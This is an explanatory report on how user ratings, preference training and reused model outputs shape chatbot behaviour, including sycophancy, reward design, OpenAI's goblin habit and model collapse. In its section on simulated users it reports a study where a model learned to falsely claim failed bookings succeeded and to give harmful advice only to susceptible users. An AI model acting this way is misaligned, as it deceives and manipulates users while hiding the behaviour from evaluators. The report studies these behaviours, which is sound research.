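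Real users are therefore harder to fool about faults they can see, as long as the company records their reactions and counts them correctly. A benchmark can test for faults users would overlook, but only those its designers thought of. Cursor uses both kinds of check. Its internal benchmark, CursorBench, comes from its own engineers' sessions, so it may represent their work better than customers' work.

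### Approval, acceptance and results

The reactions that these companies use differ in who gives them, how quickly they arrive, and whether they show that the output worked.

| Reaction | Who gives it | When | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down in ChatGPT | Users who choose to rate | During the conversation | Approval |
| Heart in Meta AI | Users who react to about one reply in 1,000 | Often at the end of a conversation | Approval, especially of tone |
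| Another message to a Meta character | Anyone who continues | Within ten minutes | Interest in continuing |
| Accepting a Cursor Tab suggestion | Everyone who sees one | Almost immediately | Whether the code looks useful |
| Keeping a Composer edit | Everyone who receives one | Within an hour for most training data | Whether the code survives early use |

Only a small, self-selected group of users leaves hearts or thumbs, while everyone who sees a code suggestion either accepts it or doesn't. Acceptance data avoids that selection bias, but acceptance still depends on who the user is. Cursor reports that junior developers are more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, while senior developers are more likely to accept code from agents. If more senior developers started using the agent, its acceptance rate could rise without any improvement in the model.

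GitHub originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For example, if users accept 60 of 100 five-character suggestions, the acceptance rate is 60% and they get 300 characters. If they accept 30 of 100 50-character suggestions, the rate is only 30%, but they get 1,500 characters. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters users keep. That number rose by 20% with its new model, while the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

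Chat assistants have no equally simple measure of whether a reply was useful. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples and suffers from selection bias, and proposes a reward model that corrects for both. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead trains the model on the user's next message, which may explain what was wrong with the reply. This method improved results on standard tests, but it can't help when users don't notice a mistake.

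Developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent went further and trained an assistant on the code that people eventually wrote. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the code before and after the user's cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes whatever is now between those two pieces as the right answer. A language model trims it to the part the user needed at the time, and the assistant trains on the result. Users then accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%.

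Training on the user's final code can teach a model an answer that it never proposed, whereas a rejection only shows that the model's answer was unwelcome. It also needs no rating from the user. Dong and colleagues argue that professional users correct the assistant's mistakes because they are responsible for the outcome. They overstate the case by calling the final code "irrefutable ground truth". If a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion without fixing it, the model is trained on its own mistake as if it were the right answer.

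Suggestions can also influence the code that people write themselves, as GPT-4's suggestions influenced human raters. Tencent could measure this the same way, by hiding suggestions for a small random sample of requests.

### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied a more harmful possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* before any of these companies published their accounts. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in most of the situations they tested.

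In one situation, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist to support a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs up if it did, so the model learned to encourage them.

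Most real people would not reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues ran versions of the therapy test in which only some users did, as few as 2%. The model learned to give harmful advice to those users while behaving normally with almost everyone else. It could identify these users from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The results were similar when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

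Average ratings can make this kind of targeting look like a small improvement. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Suppose also that honest advice gets a thumbs up from 20% of the susceptible users and 80% of the others, while harmful advice gets one from 90% of the susceptible users and 10% of the others.

| Advice | Thumbs up from 980 other users | Thumbs up from 20 susceptible users | Total |
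|---|---|---|---|
| Honest for everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Harmful for everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Harmful only for susceptible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The model gets the most approval by treating the two groups differently. In an A/B test, the company would see a 1.8% increase in positive ratings and might release the new version.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's results on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking test it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and started discouraging users from booking at all.

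Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were no different from those before training. These tests didn't include the kinds of users and requests that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The study shows that this training method can produce targeting, but not how often it happens in real products. It involved no real users, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable. They acknowledge that one of their four situations was unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but these were much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

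OpenAI, Meta and Cursor do not report any such targeting, but it wouldn't show up in the overall averages they published, and Meta broke down its heart results by type of conversation rather than by type of user. A company could look for targeting by giving the model the same request with different user histories and comparing the replies. Williams and colleagues point out that the test needs conversations like those in the training data, which outside researchers usually don't have.

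## Whether human preferences are what makes chatbots agree too much

OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it had changed several things at once. Researchers still disagree about whether people's preferences are the main reason chatbots agree too much. Many think they are, because people like agreement and preference training teaches models to agree. Others have found that models already agree too much before preference training starts, which would make the developers' choice of earlier training data more important. In that case, a company could remove all the bias from its user feedback and still release a sycophantic chatbot.

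### Evidence that people prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chat assistants trained partly on human feedback. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. To find out whether people had rewarded such behaviour, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

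Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. Stronger selection of replies with Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Later experiments measured the preference directly. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,405 people in the United States. About two-thirds of them imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behaviour. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or to disagree.

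Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. In the live chats, agreement also made people 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

The experiments compared agreeing replies to critical ones. They had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also didn't include training a model on the ratings, so the results show that an incentive exists but not how much it affects a model.

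*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this incentive in three public preference datasets. A language model graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user. It also graded whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

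| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

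In most comparisons, the preferred reply did not agree more than the other. When people did prefer the reply that agreed more, the claim often deserved agreement. This weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery, although a model could still learn from these examples that agreeing earns a reward in general.

Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live user feedback, because its users vote on replies as they use the site. It also has by far the largest gap for invalid moral or personal claims, which fits the results of Cheng and colleagues. The annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that agreed less with such claims. The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the different results.

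### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more. They assume that training finds the best balance between earning a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The probability of each reply then becomes

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

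Here β sets how strongly training shifts probability toward high-reward replies. Each reply's weight is e^(β × reward). Dividing by Z, the average weight of the starting model's replies, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the starting model's replies agree with it. If the agreeing replies have an average weight of 1.5 and the others have an average weight of 1.0, the share that agree after training is

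(0.3 × 1.5) / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.0) = 0.45 / 1.15 = 39.1%

For any behaviour that is either present or absent, the change in its share is

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share, m₁ is the average weight of replies with the behaviour, and m₀ is the average weight of replies without it. In the example this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9.1 percentage points. Training raises the behaviour exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The increase also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of replies had agreed at first, the same weights would have raised the share to just 1.5%.

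The averages must be of the weights, not the rewards, because a few very high rewards can have a large effect. Suppose β is 1 and every reply that corrects the user has a reward of 0, and so a weight of 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% have a reward of −0.3 and 10% have a reward of 2. Their average reward is −0.07, slightly lower than for corrections, but their average weight is 1.41, so training would still raise agreement from 30% to 37.6%. Comparing average rewards reliably gives the direction of the change only when β is small.

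The reward model learns its rewards from people's comparisons of replies. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to pairs in which one reply agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. If a share q of people prefer the agreeing reply in a pair, the log-odds for that pair are ln(q / (1 − q)). When the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, it gives agreement a higher average reward only if the average log-odds across these pairs are positive.

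Even if a majority prefers agreement in most pairs, the learned reward can favour correction on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing reply is dangerous. The log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09, and the learned reward would favour correction.

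Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer replies that share it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, live user feedback should be especially prone to this bias, since a thumbs up normally comes from the person who asked the question.

One test of how often reward models favour agreement used factual questions with added pressure from a user, such as a wrong suggestion. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

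They then tested whether this predicted changes in a model's behaviour. A model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The theory also gives a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

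penalty = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β

If β is 1 in the original example, the penalty is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. It lowers the average weight of agreeing replies from 1.5 to 1.0, so their share stays at 30%. When m₁ isn't greater than m₀, no penalty is needed. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method changes the result of training less than any other way of preventing the increase.

They have not tested this minimal penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. A developer also needs a reliable way to detect when a model agrees with a false belief, and the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even if the penalty works perfectly, it only restores the starting share of 30%.

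### Agreement before preference training

Critics of the preference explanation focus mainly on that starting share. In pretraining, a model becomes a base model by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to requests. Preference training usually comes after both.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families whose developers had published a version from each stage. They used three tests:

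- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back.
- A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice, and measures habits such as validating the user's feelings and accepting their assumptions.

The scores in the table are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. The last column is the change during preference training, in percentage points.

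| Test | Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
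| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was only +0.3 points. The biggest increases on ELEPHANT came during instruction tuning.

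However, the 92% figure can understate the effect of preference training. It comes from Tülu 3's scores on the opinion test, where a neutral model would score 50%. Measured from that neutral point, the instruction-tuned model's score was 83% of the score after preference training. The share of replies that opposed the user's view fell by nearly half, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

The largest later increase in OLMo 3's score on the opinion test, another 11.7 points, came in a final stage that used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and did not involve preferences.

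Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern linked to sycophancy in each model's internal activity, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Instruction and preference data activated it about equally on average in two of the three families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. That ratio doesn't measure relative influence, because preference training teaches a model from the contrast between two replies. In all three families, the preferred replies activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did, which supports the idea that preferences favour agreement.

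### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree partly because they measure two different behaviours. A model may adopt a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or it may answer correctly and then give way when the user objects. They tested both behaviours with multiple-choice questions on 13 model versions from five lineages.

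They also separated how far a user's suggestion moves a model from how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Suppose a base model favours the right option over a wrong one by 1 unit of log-odds, and a user's suggestion moves it 1.5 units towards the wrong one, so its answer changes. If a later version starts with a lead of 4 units and moves by 3, it keeps its answer, even though the suggestion moved it twice as far. A test that counts only changed answers would rate the later version as less sycophantic.

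Training after the base-model stage increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty, but claims already influenced every base model. Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind between different suggestions, the direction was the same in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that followed OLMo-2, one of the same five lineages, through pretraining. The response to a suggested answer appeared within the first few billion tokens, before anyone had rated any of the model's replies.

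But mentioning an option without saying it was right had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of this influence is not deference. A base model continues text, and an option mentioned once may become more likely to appear again.

The results were very different when users objected to an answer the model had already given. The researchers first sent the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without explaining the doubt or suggesting another answer. The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

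When the user named a wrong alternative in this second message, models trained beyond the base stage switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. They followed the same suggestion in only 12% to 52% of cases when it came with the original question. Several models switched almost as often when they had been confident as when they had been unsure.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found that base models generally give way to misleading hints much less than models with further training. But that further training includes instruction tuning, so neither this result nor Yao and colleagues' is enough to show that human preferences are the cause. Tülu 3 gave way to bare objections most often after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced this. In OLMo-2, it increased at every training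 stage.

The SycEval scores seem to contradict this account, because base models abandoned correct answers more often than instruction-tuned ones. SycEval used increasingly forceful arguments and had a language model judge free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues sent a single message and measured the probabilities of fixed options. Base models aren't built for conversation, so their results can depend heavily on the format.

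The two studies' results are more consistent for later stages. In both, preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer and made an OLMo model more likely to do so. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on how developers carry it out.

### What the stage-by-stage studies can settle

Preference training doesn't have to use human preferences. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerged during preference training, but traced it to a "teacher" model, which passed on the tendency through examples that were not about agreement. Filtering out up to 60,000 training examples had little effect, and six alternative methods of training on preferred and rejected replies produced at least as much sycophancy as the original.

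If a model supplies the preferred replies, a rise in sycophancy during preference training isn't evidence that people's preferences caused it, and a small rise doesn't show that human ratings would have been harmless. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other AI models also wrote much of the instruction data, and that those models had already been through preference training. Some of the agreement that appears during instruction tuning could therefore have come from human preferences used to train an earlier model.

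Training with automated judges can also make models agree too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention agreement, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each value, they then trained a small Llama model separately with instructions that emphasized the value and with instructions that emphasized its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training for the values and 36.9% after training for their opposites. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

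A chatbot can also agree more without further training. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these figures don't measure how much a memory feature affects real conversations.

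Another limitation is that the three models Yang and colleagues tested have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with up to 72 billion parameters and got similar results for how firmly models held their answers and how far a claim moved them. They also cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the base models agreed.

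None of the stage-by-stage experiments measured what happens when a company trains a model on its own users' ratings. They can show that a model may become sycophantic without such ratings, but they can't estimate how much OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings added to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users who rate replies to their own questions may also favour agreement more than independent raters do.

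The theory and the stage-by-stage results are compatible, because the theory predicts a change in agreement, while Yang and colleagues emphasize the level before preference training. Suppose a model already agrees with a false belief in 75% of its replies, and agreeing replies have the same 1.5 to 1.0 advantage in average weight as before. Preference training would raise the share to 81.8%. The instruction-tuned model would already have reached 92% of that final share, even though preferences caused all of the later increase. If the starting share were 91.8%, the same advantage would add only 2.6 percentage points.

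Under the theory, preference training can also reduce agreement. Public reward models scored correction above agreement on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, so training can reduce agreement on many questions while increasing it on others. The overall result depends on the mix of questions and the size of the reward differences.

The evidence therefore suggests that human preferences can make a chatbot agree more, especially when people judge advice about their own lives, but they aren't the only cause and, in the small open models, probably not the main one. A fairer test would start with one instruction-tuned model and train three copies on the same prompts and replies. The people who wrote the prompts would rate the replies for one copy, independent people for another, and an AI judge for the third. Any difference between the copies would come from who rated the replies.

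### Correcting the reward

Developers can reduce sycophancy by adjusting the reward, even if the sycophancy began earlier in training. They could start with the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest measuring how often people reward agreement with valid claims and, separately, with invalid ones, then giving more weight to examples in which the user needed correcting, but they didn't train a model on the rebalanced data.

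Another option is to edit a finished reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each one gave the correct answer the highest reward, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate came from an older model, but one of the newer ones did so 58% of the time.

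The edit starts with pairs of replies that differ in one respect, such as length. It averages the difference in the reward model's internal activity between the two kinds of reply, which gives a direction, and removes that direction from the activity before the model calculates a reward. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, and an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models was 70.1% before the edit and between 69.3% and 70.1% after it.

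The edit didn't work for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A reward model can often ignore length, since a longer reply and a shorter one can be equally correct. But agreement is good only when the user is right, so the reward model still has to distinguish the two cases. In theory, the penalty Shapira and colleagues propose avoids this problem by applying only to agreement with false beliefs.

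In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had more success by building a reward from separate, named criteria. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Language models scored replies on each criterion and ranked the replies with the constitution as a guide. The researchers then calculated the weight each criterion needed for the total scores to match the rankings.

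The grader scored each reply for sycophancy by comparing it with new replies to a version of the request that left out the user's opinion. A reply scored higher if its assessment changed with the opinion. This distinguishes agreement that depends on the user's opinion from agreement the model would have expressed anyway.

When Google's Gemma model did the ranking, the calculated weight for sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model would have hidden this problem. Replacing human raters with an AI and a set of principles therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward will discourage sycophancy.

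A developer can fix such a weight directly. Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score plus 0.2 times a sycophancy score. An honest reply that scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for sycophancy gets a reward of 4.0, while a flattering one that scores 3.5 and 3 gets 4.1. Changing the weight from 0.2 to −0.2 lowers the flattering reply's reward to 2.9 and leaves the honest one's at 4.0.

Gaebler and colleagues trained all three models on the replies that scored highest under different penalties. They asked each model to rate the same text on a five-point scale, both after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings. The difference also shrank for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the automated grader made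 mistakes.

Separate criteria can also limit biases that nobody has identified in advance. In another experiment, the researchers changed some preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. As they changed more labels, models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the criteria changed little. The criteria could measure whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so the reward could less easily reflect the stereotype.

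These experiments selected the best reply from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model keeps producing new replies and can learn to produce ones that score well because of gaps in the criteria or errors in the scoring. Gaebler and colleagues have not tested whether their correction would still work in that setting.

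## Model outputs reused as training data

Developers often train new models on text or labels that earlier models produced. People may choose, post or reward these outputs, but they don't write them, so a model's tendencies can pass to later models even if no user liked those tendencies.

### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI designed this reward itself, so this was not a case of a model exploiting user ratings.

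The first clue was users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions, OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, but this explained only part of the pattern.

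OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, so differences in score could not be due to some tasks calling for goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit did not stay there. As goblins became more common with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

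1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. This increase is consistent with the loop, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the reused outputs. The reward could have caused some of the spread directly, without steps 4 and 5.

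OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding app, Codex. The instruction told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. This only suppressed the habit, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch the instruction off.

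### When reused labels strengthen a bias

Reusing a model's outputs as training data can make a bias worse. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) showed in *Data Feedback Loops* that whether this happens depends on how closely the outputs match the data the model learned from.

Suppose people have labelled 60% of a set of photos "nurse" and 40% "doctor", and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likelier label will label every photo in the next batch "nurse". If a developer adds as many of these labels as there are human ones, the combined data will be 80% "nurse". A model that instead samples in proportion, labelling a random 60% of the photos "nurse", keeps the split at 60/40.

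However, the first model is more accurate. It always answers "nurse" and is right 60% of the time, while the model that samples is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A developer who chooses the more accurate model would therefore choose the one that distorts the next dataset.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the bias can grow. Suppose that each round adds m human labels and k model labels to the existing data, and that a model's bias is never more than δ away from the bias of its training data. Then the model's bias always stays within

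(m + k) / m × δ

of the bias in the original human data. To see where the limit comes from, suppose the training data are b away from the human labels. The new model labels can be up to b + δ away, while the new human labels are not away at all. The data stop drifting when b = k × (b + δ) / (m + k), which gives b = kδ/m. The model can add another δ, for a total of (m + k)δ/m.

If δ is one percentage point, the bias can grow by at most two points when half the new labels come from the model, and by at most five points when 80% do. For the model that always answers "nurse", δ is 40 points, so the limit is too high to be useful.

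The researchers tested this in three experiments. In the first, half of the images in a dataset showed dogs, and a classifier labelled some of the new images in each of about 90 rounds. The share of images the classifier called dogs rose by only 0.3 percentage points when it supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Its accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing. This classifier always picked the most likely label, but classifiers that fit their training data very closely can behave as if they were sampling labels.

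The second experiment used photos of activities such as cooking. Among activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels, and to 97% when it supplied 80% of them. For activities that mostly showed men, the model came to predict "male" more often.

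In the third, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences from a collection that included many toxic ones, and 80% of the new training text came from the model. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which picks each next word at random from the likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. The human text averaged 0.1 quotation marks per completion. The model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result was beyond the theoretical limit, although beam search doesn't meet the theory's conditions.

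Toxicity moved the other way. The human completions were toxic 23% of the time and the first model's 14.5%. As the loop continued, the model's rate fell to 11.5% with beam search and stayed the same with sampling. A loop can therefore make a model less toxic, but only because the first model happened to be less toxic than the human completions.

Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted the model to stabilize beam search, training it five times as long on the same data. The final model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7. But its completions fitted the prompts less well, and the share of its five-word sequences that also appeared in the training data rose from 11% to 25%. These are serious drawbacks for most products, so the experiment is more useful as a test of the theory than as a remedy.

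The theory also assumes that every model output enters the data. In practice, people post the outputs they like, and developers keep the ones with high scores. Suppose 1% of a model's stories contain a certain joke, and people are twice as likely to post a story that has it. If each new model trains only on the posted stories and includes the joke as often as they do, the joke appears in more than half of the stories after seven rounds. If new human stories make up half the training data in every round, and 1% of them contain the joke, its share levels off at about 7%. In this example, human data limit the effect of people's choices but don't eliminate it.

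### Model collapse

Proportional sampling preserves common patterns on average, but rare ones can disappear by chance. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain custom, a random set of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on a set that omits the custom can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on that model's outputs.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when models are trained on model outputs. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their outputs have little variety and bear little resemblance to the original data.

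In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly, though these models also trained for longer.

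All of these models generated their datasets with beam search, which had multiplied quotation marks in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. The chance loss of rare items may therefore explain only part of the damage.

Early studies of model collapse mostly discarded the old data after each generation, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's outputs to everything that came before. For a simple linear model, they could calculate the error exactly:

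error when replacing data = c × n

error when accumulating data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If the first model's error is c, the error after ten generations is 10c when each generation's data replace the earlier data and 1.55c when the data accumulate. After 100 generations, the errors are 100c and 1.63c. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²c/6, or about 1.64c, because the data from generation n are only 1/n of the total when they are added, and the error they add depends on the square of that share.

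Experiments with small language models agreed with the theory. Replacing earlier data with model outputs made the models worse, while adding the outputs to it kept their test error the same or lowered it. The amount of data did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets without the original text still got worse, though more slowly. Image models trained on accumulated data got slightly worse. The faces they generated still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

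Work from 2025 and 2026 has clarified part of this dispute. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is unavoidable if synthetic data completely replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, reviewed 28 papers and concluded that runaway errors are unlikely when data accumulate, as they do on the internet. They still expect models to lose some rare cases, which can particularly harm small groups of people, but don't know how many cases will be lost or how quickly.

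They also found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. In one earlier experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had stopped growing.

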